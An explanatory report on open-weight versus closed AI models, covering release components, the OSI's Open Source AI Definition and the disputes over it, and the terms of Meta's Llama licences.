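# Open and closed AI models: the ethical and risk arguments, and the positions of the Open Source Initiative and Meta

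## What it means to open or close an AI model

An AI model is, in practical terms, a large file of numbers plus the software that runs it. Developers produce the numbers through training, in which a program repeatedly feeds the model text, images or other data, measures how far its output falls from what the data contain, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the output. The finished numbers, called weights or parameters, determine how the model responds to what a user types. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but anyone who has the weights can copy them about as easily as any other very large file.

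If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, run it and change it. Such a model is called open-weight, regardless of the licence terms or what else the developer withholds. A model is closed if the developer keeps the weights private and offers access only through its own or its partners' services, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude. "Open source AI" is a stricter term than "open-weight", though many people use them interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, reserves "open source AI" for systems that anyone may use, study, modify and share, and that come with what people need to do so.

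### The parts of a release

A developer can release more than a model's weights. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) lists training data, weights and code as the three main components. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, groups components by whether they let an outsider use the model itself, analyse its risks or replicate it. A list of six parts is more useful for understanding what a particular release permits.

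The weights matter most because they let an outsider run the model on their own machines, paying only for hardware and electricity, or choose among companies that will host it. A hospital can train the model further on patient records without sending them to the developer. Researchers can examine which of its internal values change with different inputs. Without the weights, an outsider can only send inputs and read outputs, on terms the provider sets, and a product built on the model stops working if the provider retires it. However, as Solaiman points out, ordinary consumer hardware cannot run the largest models, so many people who could legally download one still need somebody else's computers to use it.

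The code that runs a model loads its weights and carries out the calculations in the right order. Without this code, or a description good enough to rewrite it, the weights are unlabelled numbers of little use to anyone, so developers who publish weights almost always publish the code too.

Training code prepares the data and trains the model. Someone who has it can see how the developer made the model, repeat the process at a smaller scale, or change one step and observe the effect. Someone with only the weights can adjust the finished model but cannot remake it. Developers withhold training code to protect a competitive advantage or intellectual property. Solaiman notes that they sometimes withhold it because others could repurpose it to build harmful systems.

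With a model's training data, an outsider can check for private or copyrighted material, look for the source of a bias, and see whether the data included questions from a benchmark test, in which case a high score may reflect memory rather than skill. Without the data, people have to guess at these things from the model's behaviour. Developers cite consent, privacy and intellectual property as reasons to withhold training data, and few release it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that included the full recipe for its data. Even published data are hard to inspect, because the collections are vast and few tools exist for analysing them.

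Some developers also publish checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. These allow experiments that cannot be done with the finished model alone. In one study that the Open Source Initiative describes, researchers inserted new information into a model's training data and watched the model memorise or forget it. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) needed about twenty checkpoints from each of several models to test whether abilities appear in a consistent order during training. Its choice of models was limited because few model families come with enough checkpoints.

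Documentation covers the technical report, the results of the developer's own tests, and details such as the settings of the training run. Users can learn from it what the developer checked and what shortcomings it found. A company can publish documentation without releasing anything else, so it can be transparent about a closed model. However, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the most capable systems are the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and even the number of parameters.

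Finally, the licence sets out what the recipient may legally do. Some licences permit nearly everything, while others contain use restrictions, which forbid certain uses, such as weapons work or surveillance. A company that downloads weights with no licence can run them but takes a legal risk if it builds a business on them. A permissive licence does not supply parts of a model that were not released. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) says that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's first report carried an OSI-approved licence, but that this does not make them open source AI.

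### Three releases side by side

The OSI uses Olmo as its example of a release with everything included. Olmo is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research nonprofit in Seattle. The table compares it with a typical closed model and a typical open-weight model.

| Part | Closed model behind a paid service (Claude, ChatGPT) | Open-weight model (Moonshot AI's Kimi family) | Olmo |
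|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Kept by the developer | Downloadable | Downloadable, with checkpoints |
| Running code | Kept; the provider runs the model | Public | Public |
| Training code | Kept | Usually kept | Public |
| Training data | Kept | Kept | Public |
| Documentation | Whatever the developer chooses to publish | Technical report, with little on the data | Report on the whole process |
| Licence | Terms of service | Varies, from permissive to restrictive | Permissive |

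The difference between the second and third columns is easy to underrate. An auditor or a scientist will notice at once what an open-weight model lacks, but a user who only wants a cheap, private assistant gets nearly everything they need from one and may never notice.

Fully open models seem to perform modestly worse than open-weight models of the same size. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the third generation of Olmo models, the 32-billion-parameter version beat the other fully open models of similar or larger size and came within a few points of strong open-weight models in mathematics and programming. The 7-billion-parameter version trailed the best open-weight models in the same subjects. But both versions are small by current standards. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had about a trillion parameters in 2025, and no developer has published a frontier model together with its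 data and training code.

### Release as a gradient

In 2023, Solaiman, then at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, proposed that release is a gradient from closed to open rather than a choice between the two. Solaiman identified six steps on this gradient, based on systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022.

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system, as with DeepMind's language model Gopher. Outsiders may not know that it exists.
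2. Gradual or staged: the developer releases the system in stages and uses the time between them to study harms. OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019.
3. Hosted: people use the model through a website or app, as with the image generator Midjourney, and can do little beyond entering a request and reading the result.
4. Access through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which a customer's software sends requests to the model. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 this way. Customers can build products and sometimes adjust the model, and researchers can probe it systematically.
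5. Downloadable: the weights are public but other components, often the training data, are not.
6. Fully open: every component is public, as with BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than a thousand researchers built together.

The more open a system is, the more thoroughly outsiders can audit and study it, and the less control the developer has over misuse. At each step from closed to open, the developer can also choose whether to give access to everyone or only to approved applicants. Restricting access works tolerably for a service, where the provider can revoke an account, but badly for a download, since an approved researcher can pass the file to a colleague.

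The gradient improved on the two-way split, but it combines different things in a single scale. Staged release concerns timing, while the other steps concern what people receive. A model with public data and a restrictive licence has no obvious place on the scale, and Solaiman acknowledged that it does not capture every detail of a release. Later frameworks from Stanford, Radboud University and the Linux Foundation score each component separately. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) says this approach is probably better.

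### What a developer can control after release

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a finished model behaves. A law firm might collect a few thousand examples of good contract summaries and train the model on them until it writes summaries in the same style. This costs a tiny fraction of the original training because the model already has its general abilities. Some closed providers offer fine-tuning as a service and can inspect the examples and refuse the job, but someone with a downloaded copy of a model can fine-tune it on anything.

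Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a second model to produce similar ones. The second model gains some of the first one's ability without its developer having to work out how to create it from scratch. Open weights make distillation easier, but the method needs only answers, so closed models can be distilled too. Providers of closed models usually forbid this in their terms of service, and accusations that Chinese developers did it anyway became part of the 2026 dispute over open weights.

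Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers build some into the model, mainly by training it to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model. A filter may check each request before the model receives it, and another may check the answer before the user sees it. A provider can also limit how many requests a customer sends and look for suspicious patterns in an account's activity.

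The safeguards around a model depend on where it runs. A closed model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can keep records of requests, spot a customer who asks about nerve agents every day, close the account, fix a filter overnight, or withdraw the model from everyone at once. A downloaded model runs on the user's own machine, possibly offline, and the developer receives no record of its use. The user can leave out the filters and fine-tune away the refusals trained into the weights. If the developer discovers a danger a month later and stops offering the file, existing copies still work, and their owners can make more. The developer can sue someone who breaks the licence's terms, but only if it can identify them.

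Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can monitor its customers just as OpenAI can, but a customer turned away by one host can try another or download the weights. Users have also found prompts that get around closed models' safeguards, and the weights of closed models can leak. In 2022, Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, starting with a hosted version, but Solaiman records that the weights leaked twelve days later.

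### Where "open source" comes from

The debate over open and closed AI models uses terms that were first applied to software. Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and a computer usually translates it into machine code, which is effectively unreadable to people. A company that sells only the machine code lets customers run a program but not understand or repair it. Richard Stallman, an American programmer who founded the Free Software Foundation in 1985, argued that users were entitled to more. The free software movement came to express this as four freedoms that users can exercise without asking the rights holder for permission: to use a program for any purpose, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes.

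The OSI began in 1998, when a group of programmers wanted a name and a case for sharing source code that would appeal to businesses. Its Open Source Definition, adapted from the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer project, sets ten conditions for a software licence. These include allowing free redistribution and modified versions, and requiring that the program come with its source code. Point 5 forbids discrimination against persons or groups, and point 6 forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour, such as business or genetic research. A licence therefore can't exclude armies or the author's competitors. Much of the dispute over the licence for Llama, the family of models that Meta has described as open source, concerns these two points.

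The Open Source Definition is hard to apply to AI because a model has no exact counterpart to source code. Weights are as unreadable as machine code, but anyone who has them can modify the model by fine-tuning them directly. The training data and training code show how the weights were produced, but almost no one can afford to rerun the training. In October 2024, the OSI published a separate Open Source AI Definition, which requires the weights, the code and a detailed description of the data.

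### Open and closed models in late 2026

Open-weight models now handle most of the traffic on some platforms where customers can choose freely between models. One is OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from dozens of companies. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models processed 78% of the platform's tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in late November 2026, up from 31% about a year earlier. Customers still spent nearly three-quarters of their money on closed models. At Vercel, a cloud company with a similar service, open-weight models accounted for 56% of tokens and 14% of estimated spending in August, according to *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). Their share of tokens there had passed 70% by October, heise online (2026) reported.

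Larger companies have moved more slowly. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that the open-weight share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November across thousands of enterprises whose traffic the software firm Databricks tracks.

None of these figures measures a share of the whole market, because they omit people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly and people who run open weights on their own machines. Token counts also give heavy weight to software agents, which reread their earlier work at every step. Agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November but only 21% of its requests, and a developer with that much text to process has good reason to pick a cheap model. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026), who compiles such data, calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise". The overall trend is still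 clear enough, as is the difference between volume and revenue.

Open-weight models trail closed models in capability by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight model on December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and found that a publicly available closed model had first matched its score on a broad index of tests 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, the lag was 177 days. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, put the average lag at four months in a May 2026 analysis. The lag is longer in some fields that matter for safety, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. All these estimates count from when a closed model became publicly available, but the companies that build closed models may have had the same abilities in private for some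 time before that.

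## The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI

The OSI's definition of open source software depends heavily on its second point, which requires a program to come with source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". This rule stops a company from publishing deliberately scrambled code and calling it open. In 2022 the OSI began to ask what the preferred form of an AI system would be, since people change such systems by adjusting weights, data or training code. It answered with version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), which its board approved in October 2024.

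### What the definition requires

The Open Source Initiative defines an open source AI as a system released under terms and in a way that give everyone the free software movement's four freedoms: to use, study, modify and share it. The definition keeps the movement's wording almost unchanged, but specifies that people may inspect the system's components and change its output. As with open source software, the terms cannot forbid particular uses.

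The definition makes access to the preferred form for making modifications a precondition of the four freedoms, because permission to modify a system is of little use to someone who lacks the means to do it. For machine learning, the preferred form consists of data information, code and parameters.

Data information is an account of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe where all the data came from, including any it cannot share, what they cover, and how it obtained, selected, labelled, processed and filtered them. It must also list all the training data that are publicly available or that others can get from third parties, free or for a fee, and say where to find them.

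Code means the complete source code for training and running the system, including the programs that processed and filtered the data, the settings of the training run and the tests. All of it must carry an OSI-approved licence. This requirement looks stricter than the one for open source software, whose authors have never had to publish their compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that training code, unlike compilers, is not standardised.

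Parameters are the weights and other configuration settings. Developers may include checkpoints, but the definition does not require them. It requires "OSI-approved terms" for parameters rather than a licence, because it is still unclear whether weights can be copyrighted.

The OSI applies the same requirements whether a developer calls its release a system, a model or a set of weights, so weights count as open source only if they come with the data information and the code. Developers may require anyone who releases a modified version to do so on the original terms, a condition known as copyleft. The definition does not cover safety, which the OSI treats as a separate topic.

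### How the OSI made it

Medical data were already a problem at the first meeting, in San Francisco in June 2023. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Towards a definition of "Open Artificial Intelligence"*, participants asked whether an open system would have to reveal a single patient's tumour scans, and one worried that models would be biased if people withheld their health records.

The OSI had planned to finish the definition in 2025. Its partners thought that was too slow, since companies were already using the term "open source AI" as they pleased and European regulators might write their own definition. The board set a deadline of October 2024. It required the definition to have support from developers, deployers, users and people affected by AI, and to come with real examples of systems that qualified. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American philanthropy, gave a grant for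 international outreach, and the OSI hired a firm called Do Big Good to run the consultation. According to the OSI, more than fifty volunteers from about thirty countries took part.

Participants in workshops in Monterey, Raleigh and Addis Ababa drafted the wording of the four freedoms in late 2023. In February 2024, four working groups took up the harder question of which components to require. Each examined one system: Meta's Llama 2, the multilingual model BLOOM, the research model Pythia, or the computer vision project OpenCV. The OSI lists 32 members, including two Meta employees in the Llama group, staff of Google, Microsoft, Intel and Samsung, and researchers from universities and health bodies in Africa, Europe and Brazil. Members voted in a public spreadsheet on whether each component was needed to use, study, modify or share the system.

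In the tally, the training code, the code for running the model, the architecture and the parameters ranked as "required", the code for preparing the data as "likely required", and the training data as "maybe required". The OSI then drew its line between "likely" and "maybe". The OSI described this line as arbitrary and said it was testing whether Llama or another plainly unqualified system would pass if the definition did not require the training data. It also wanted to see whether Pythia would still qualify, because Pythia's training data were under legal challenge in the United States.

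The OSI has since cited the working groups as support for leaving the data out. The tally shows that volunteers ranked code above data, but not that they thought people could do without the data. The OSI itself decided where to draw the line. Testing a definition against clear cases is reasonable, but the choice then has to be justified by the arguments for it, because a vote of 32 people that ended in "maybe" cannot settle much.

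Critics also found a flaw in the voting, in which only the Llama group had been able to cast a vote of minus one. The OSI recounted without those votes and got the same result. Broader complaints were that the process was undemocratic, that the selection of volunteers was biased, and that there was no consensus. Some companies said they had no time to agree on an official position. The OSI later conceded that the pace had sometimes hindered consensus. A two-day workshop on training data, the most disputed subject, took place in Paris less than three weeks before the definition's release, but the definition did not depend on its outcome.

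The definition's endorsers at its launch included the Mozilla Foundation, the Linux company SUSE, Bloomberg and EleutherAI (the research group that built Pythia), but none of the largest AI developers.

### Why describe the data instead of releasing them?

The OSI's argument, pieced together from its several explanations, runs roughly as follows:

1. Open source requires a developer to hand over the form in which people prefer to modify a system, so that everyone can change it as freely as the developer can.
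2. People who modify a trained model work mostly with its weights and code, and do not necessarily use the original training data.
3. Developers may lawfully train on much data that they may not lawfully pass on.
4. If open source AI had to include all its training data, its developers could use only data that they were free to share, while closed developers could use everything else.
5. A detailed description, together with the code, is enough for others to rebuild the system with data of their own.
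6. So the definition should always require the description and the code, but not always the data.

The legal point is the strongest. The main example in the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) is European copyright law, which allows developers to train on protected works under certain exceptions but gives them no right to redistribute them. Countries also disagree about what is in the public domain; Italy, for example, asserts rights over Michelangelo's David. Patients may agree to let a hospital use their scans to develop a diagnostic tool without agreeing to let it publish them. Any very large dataset will also contain some copyrighted material by accident, so if open source status required releasing all training data, a model could lose that status over a single discovery. Stefano Maffulli, the OSI's executive director at the time, argued in All Things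 Open's *For the good of us all* that these legal problems also affect competition, because large corporations can afford to work through them and small developers often cannot.

The claim that training data are not source code is weaker. The OSI contrasts a language model with the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. People wrote the kernel line by line, and anyone can rebuild it reliably from its source, whereas a model acquires its abilities in training, which even its developer may be unable to repeat exactly. This is true, but it shows only that data and source code differ in some respects. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) accepts the difference but argues that "open source" can apply to AI only by analogy. On that analogy, the training data are the component most like source code. Open Future, a European think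 tank, disagrees on this point but welcomed the definition and organised a workshop with the OSI.

What someone needs to modify a model depends on the change they want to make. A company that wants a model to write in its house style needs the weights and some examples of its own, while a researcher who wants to know how the model would have turned out without certain websites in its training data needs the original data.

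The OSI says that a rule requiring the release of all training data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. Open Future agreed in 2024 that openly licensed material was too scarce and too narrow for training large models. In *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments*, a thread on the OSI's forum, a critic answered that StarCoder2, a model for programming, and Olmo already came with their datasets. Both draw heavily on material collected from public websites and code repositories. They show that a developer can publish its training data, which is easier than training only on openly licensed work. EleutherAI has since expanded the niche by releasing the Common Pile, a large collection of openly licensed text, but no frontier model has come out of that niche.

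Maffulli also compared the treatment of data to an exception in the GNU General Public License, the free software licence that Stallman wrote. The exception lets programmers leave out the operating system's standard components when they publish source code. The comparison doesn't help much, because recipients normally have those components already, whereas nobody outside the hospital has the patient records.

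### When must the developer share the data?

The OSI's pages differ on what they require for training data. The definition calls for a description of all the data and a list of the data others can obtain, but it does not explicitly require developers to release any. The FAQ goes further and sorts training data into four classes.

| Class of data | What it covers | What the FAQ requires |
|---|---|---|
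| Open | Data that anyone may copy, modify and share again | The data |
| Public | Data that anyone can inspect while they stay available | Full details of where to get them |
| Obtainable | Data that others can acquire, perhaps for a fee | Full details of where to get them |
| Unshareable | Data that the developer cannot pass on for a reason it can explain, such as personal information | A detailed description |

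The FAQ also includes "all legally shareable data" in the preferred form, as does the Open Source Initiative's *Clarifying Misunderstandings About the Open Source AI Definition*. The 2025 conference report normally requires the complete data and accepts detailed information only where the data can't be distributed. In September 2026 the Open Source Initiative wrote that open source AI comes with either the training data or a detailed account of how the developer built that data, and set no condition on the choice between the two.

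These differences would matter to a developer that trained a model on openly licensed books and published a perfect catalogue of them but no copies. The model would pass under the definition's text and the September 2026 wording, but it would fail under the FAQ unless the OSI accepted a link to somebody else's copy as sharing.

Part of the confusion began during drafting. In *The Open Source AI Definition v.1.0-RC1 is available for comments*, the forum notice for the first release candidate (a nearly finished draft), the OSI admitted that it had failed to make a basic requirement clear in trying to accommodate data that developers cannot supply. The FAQ probably reflects the OSI's intent, which is that developers should share what the law allows and describe the rest. But the definition is the text the board approved, and a company's lawyers will read it first.

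Even the FAQ's version gives developers wide discretion over which data to share. The OSI explains in the FAQ that a developer may be confident that it can use some data but unsure whether it can promise that someone in another country can too. A cautious company could classify nearly all its data as unshareable for this reason. A participant in the forum thread *The OSAID requires training data to be shared* called this a loophole and predicted that nobody would be able to enforce the rule.

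### Which systems pass

To meet the OSI's definition, the developer of a model trained on public web pages must publish the weights, all the code, a list of the pages with their addresses, and an account of how it chose and filtered them. It need not host copies of pages that it has no right to distribute. The weakness of this approach is that pages change and disappear. The OSI acknowledges this and relies on the developer's account to compensate, but the account is a poor replacement for the missing pages.

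A model trained on hospital records can meet the definition even if the hospital releases none of them. The hospital must explain in detail what the records contain and how it collected, labelled and prepared them for training. Another hospital could then build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records and train a similar model, but it could not check whether the first hospital had labelled its scans correctly. The first hospital must still make the weights public, so it would need to be confident that nobody could extract patients' details from them.

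If a company publishes only a model's weights, the model does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, even under a licence that permits everything, because the definition also requires the data information and the training code.

Volunteers tested drafts of the definition on thirteen systems in 2024. Pythia, Olmo, Google's T5, and Amber and CrystalCoder from the research project LLM360 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon, a model from the United Arab Emirates, would probably have passed under different licences. Llama 2, Grok from Elon Musk's xAI, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mixtral from the French company Mistral failed. The OSI reported no verdict on the rest.

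These results are uncertain because most of the volunteers couldn't find the documentation they needed to finish their reviews, and LLM360 assessed its own models. The OSI describes the exercise as a learning moment and does not certify AI systems. It approves legal terms, as it does for software, and leaves developers to declare that a system complies. This works well for software, since anyone can check whether the source code is there. For an AI system, someone has to judge whether the data description would enable a skilled person to build an equivalent system, and no one is responsible for making that judgement.

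Few prominent models would meet the definition today. Mozilla's August 2026 survey found no full data recipe among sixteen notable open releases, which suggests that all sixteen would fail the data information requirement.

### Objections to the definition

Most critics object that nobody can fully study or modify a system without its training data. Suppose a medical chatbot repeats a false claim about a drug. An engineer with the weights can fine-tune the model to stop repeating it. With the code and the data information, she can also see what kinds of text the developer trained the model on and how the developer filtered them. But she needs the data itself to find the documents that contained the claim and see what else was wrong with them. The OSI says its approach lets others build on a system using the same information as the original developers, but a critic in the forum thread *A Journey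 toward defining Open Source AI* replied that the information those developers had was the data.

The OSI answers that its software definition doesn't demand full reproducibility either. That definition requires the source code, which lets others rebuild a program exactly if they want to. The OSI also says that anyone who distrusts a model's unshareable data can retrain the model without it, and that other bodies are free to set stricter standards. Retraining is realistic for small models, but hardly anyone could pay to retrain a large one.

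The Free Software Foundation took a stricter position than the OSI in October 2024, while working on its own criteria. It said it could not call a machine learning application free unless the training data also gave users the four freedoms. It accepted that a developer might have good moral reasons to withhold medical records, and that using such a system might be excusable, but it would still call the system nonfree. The foundation and the OSI could thus disagree only about what to call a hospital's model, while agreeing that the hospital acted well in publishing it.

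Some forum participants proposed a compromise: outsiders must be able to get the training data on the same terms as the developer did, whatever the licence. This would admit a model trained on public web pages but exclude one trained on hospital records. It would also meet much of the copyright argument, because the developer would not have to redistribute anything. The OSI objects that the compromise would exclude medical AI, but it looks reasonable to anyone who thinks a model built on secret records is not open source.

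Other critics think the OSI should never have written a separate definition. Amanda Brock, who leads OpenUK and once sat on the OSI's board, told the open source news site FOSS Force in 2025 that the existing Open Source Definition works and that people should apply suitable standards to each component. Software, data and weights raise different legal questions, so Brock would add at most a definition for models, and OpenUK avoids the phrase "open source AI" where it can. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition and co-founded the OSI, also thinks it can apply to AI as it stands. Perens added that if an AI remembers its conversations, its users become contributors to an open source project, and many would rather keep their conversations private. This objection seems the weakest, because a service can store what it remembers about a user separately from the weights, and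 publishing the model does not publish those records. The problem arises only if a developer trains the model on users' conversations.

The OSI replies that the software definition doesn't settle the central question of what the preferred form of an AI system is. The question also needed an answer for legal reasons, because the European Union's AI Act gives open source systems certain exemptions and its drafters struggled to say which systems qualified.

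Brock and Perens both believe that the new definition has weakened the term. Brock cited a Meta-sponsored report that gave its own definitions of open source AI and even of open source software. She thought this would not have happened if the OSI had left the subject alone. Perens observed that the OSAID was supposed to reduce open-washing, or claiming credit for openness while withholding important parts, but that a year later the OSI was still naming open-washing as the problem. He added that most AI vendors have not accepted the OSI's authority.

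Maffulli replied that a definition suited to AI would bring clarity. The evidence so far suggests that it has brought some. The definition cannot have caused AI companies to use "open source" loosely, because Meta was already describing Llama 2 that way in 2023. It has not stopped them either, and the OSI acknowledges that many people still say "open source AI" when they mean open weights. Meta felt obliged to disagree with the definition publicly, which Open Future saw as an early sign of its influence. That is a modest achievement, but it suggests that some people take the definition seriously.

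The opposite complaint is that the definition asks too much. A company that lists all its training data gives competitors useful information and copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit. Open Future cites both fears as reasons developers have been disclosing less. Publishing training code also gives away something valuable. A developer may therefore publish only its weights, and even if they are excellent, permissively licensed and benefit millions of people, it gets no more credit under the OSI's definition than a company that publishes nothing. Open Future also thought the definition too conservative about licences, since it excludes the many models whose licences forbid specified harmful uses.

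The OSI treats open source as a threshold, and developers who don't meet it can still publish weights alone and describe them accurately. The complaint that the definition excludes too much is therefore not a very strong objection to its wording, since the software definition also excludes most commercial software and succeeded anyway. The complaint is stronger as a prediction that, if almost no leading developer is willing to meet the standard, the public will learn what "open source AI" means from companies that don't meet it.

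### Mozilla's framework

An alternative to asking whether a system is open source is to describe how open each part is. Mark Surman of Mozilla set out a framework for this in August 2026, in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*. The framework grew out of a 2024 meeting of more than forty researchers, developers and policy specialists that Mozilla held with Columbia University, and Surman and colleagues published the full version in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal. It treats openness as a gradient and assesses data, code, weights, documentation and other components separately, so it can describe a system as open in its weights but closed in its data. It also attributes risk to the whole system, including the safeguards around a model and the setting where people use it, rather than to the weights alone.

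The framework deliberately sets no correct level of openness. This makes it better than the OSAID at describing the models people use, nearly all of which fall between the extremes. It is less useful to a legislator who wants to exempt open source developers from a rule, because an exemption needs a cut-off, which the framework lacks. A vendor can also advertise its most open component without mentioning the rest. The OSI defends its threshold on similar grounds. Linux and BSD, two families of free operating systems, have very different licences, but both count as open source.

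The two approaches are compatible, and the Mozilla Foundation endorsed the OSAID in 2024. Open Future had suggested combining them in a tiered standard like one from the Linux Foundation, in which the top tier requires developers to share their training data. The OSI chose a single threshold because it wanted a clear answer about which systems comply.

### The OSI's position in 2026

By September 2026, open-weight models were at the centre of a political dispute, and the OSI was among those calling for the United States to develop more open models. It welcomed open weights as a clear improvement on closed models, but said they let people exercise "some freedoms, but not all, and only to a certain degree". Someone with only the weights can change a model's behaviour within limits but cannot fully investigate why it gives a particular answer.

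The OSI's argument against settling for open weights also partly supports a stricter definition than its own. Its example of what open source makes possible was a study of memorisation that relied on Olmo's full training data and checkpoints. A developer could meet the OSAID without releasing either, and researchers could not then repeat the study on that developer's model.

The OSI has been considering a revision of the definition for at least a year. According to the programme for All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1*, an October 2025 conference session, the session would include news of recommendations to the board "toward an updated version". In 2026 the OSI set up a two-year fellowship with Duke University. The fellowship's work includes potential updates or revisions to the definition, according to the OSI's *Open Source AI Fellowship*.

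The Open Source Initiative then held two meetings, in Raleigh on October 21 and in Barcelona on October 27. *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to discuss the definition's effects, use in practice and future, and to identify where they agreed and disagreed. The meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The organization's November 10 recap confirms that the Raleigh meeting was about the definition's future. Version 1.0 of the definition was still current that month.

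## Whether Meta's models are open source

Meta has called its Llama models open source since it released Llama 2 in July 2023. Anyone who accepts Meta's terms can download the weights, so the dispute over the label is mostly about what the terms allow. Meta changed the terms several times as it released new versions, and in 2026 it moved to a new model family, Muse, with different licences.

### The Llama licences

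The Llama licences are generous to most developers. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) gives people a free, worldwide right to use, copy, modify and distribute the model, and they own the modifications they make. The dispute over whether the models are open source is about the exceptions to these rights.

If a company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before Llama 2 came out, the company has no rights under the licence unless Meta grants them "in its sole discretion". The same clause appears in Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025). Meta counts users only at the release date, so a start-up that later passes 700 million can keep using the version it has, but would need permission for the next one. In practice the clause affects a few very large companies such as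 Google and Microsoft. Both still distribute Llama, and Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* lists their cloud services among its hosting partners. The clause therefore seems to serve more to make the largest companies negotiate than to ban them from using Llama.

Every version also comes with an acceptable use policy, and anyone who breaks the policy breaks the licence. Many of the uses that Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids are illegal anyway, such as fraud and human trafficking. Others can be lawful, including military work, nuclear applications and the operation of critical infrastructure or heavy machinery. According to Meta's FAQ, an electric company that runs a city's grid may not use Llama to manage the grid, but may use it for unrelated work. Researchers and government agencies can ask Meta to permit a forbidden use, and Meta considers these requests case by case.

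Meta's *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2 also withholds the licence's rights over multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. Meta kept the clause for Llama 3.3, where it had no effect because the model was text only, as Meta told ptrdvn, a Hugging Face user who asked about it in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?* The clause covers every Llama 4 model, since all of them are multimodal.

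People in the EU can still use products that others build with these models. According to Meta, a company based elsewhere may sell such products in the EU and have staff in its EU office develop them. A Californian company could therefore build an image-reading assistant on Llama 4 in its Berlin office and sell it there, but a German company has no right to do the same.

Meta's terms on distillation became looser over the same period. The Llama 2 licence forbids using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model, and Meta's FAQ says that Llama 3 had the same restriction. Since the *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024), Meta has let developers train other models on Llama's outputs, but any such model they distribute must have a name beginning with "Llama". The naming rule applies even to a developer who builds a model from scratch and uses Llama only to generate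 some of the training data.

The user limit and the list of forbidden uses apply to every version. The table shows the terms that changed.

| Version | Release | Training other models on its outputs | Exclusion of EU-based developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | No | None |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | No | None |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Yes, with "Llama" in the new model's name | None |
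| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | Yes, with the same naming rule | Multimodal models only |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | Yes, with the same naming rule | Multimodal models only, of which it has none |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Yes, with the same naming rule | Multimodal models only, which means all of them |

A less noticed term ends the licence of anyone who sues Meta claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe their intellectual property. A publisher that sued because Llama reproduced its books would lose the right to use Llama. Apache 2.0, a widely used open source licence, contains a milder version that covers only patent lawsuits and withdraws only patent rights.

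Meta words its legal documents more carefully than its publicity. The Llama 2 and Llama 4 licences both describe the model as "Meta's proprietary" material. In its FAQ, Meta does not answer yes or no to the question of whether Llama models are open source. It says they come under "a bespoke commercial license that balances open access" with protections against misuse.

### The Open Source Initiative's verdict

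In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* (2023), the Open Source Initiative welcomed Llama 2 for making powerful AI easier to get, but asked Meta to stop calling the model open source. It said that Meta was confusing the term with "resources available to some users under some conditions". It based its case on points 5 and 6 of the Open Source Definition, which forbid discrimination against persons or groups and against fields of endeavour.

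The user limit breaks point 5. The OSI said that a licence that keeps competitors from using Llama is not open source, because open source lets people decide how to use a technology without first having to deal with anyone else. It did not question Meta's wish to exclude competitors.

The acceptable use policy breaks point 6. The OSI argued that nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for, and that the Linux kernel came to be used in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets because its licence allowed use in every field. It thought some of the uses Meta forbids, such as work on critical infrastructure or controlled substances, might greatly benefit society. It also objected to the requirement to obey the law, since laws differ between countries and some are unjust. People have to obey the law anyway, but the requirement also lets Meta end the licence of, say, a dissident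 who uses Llama to break a censorship law.

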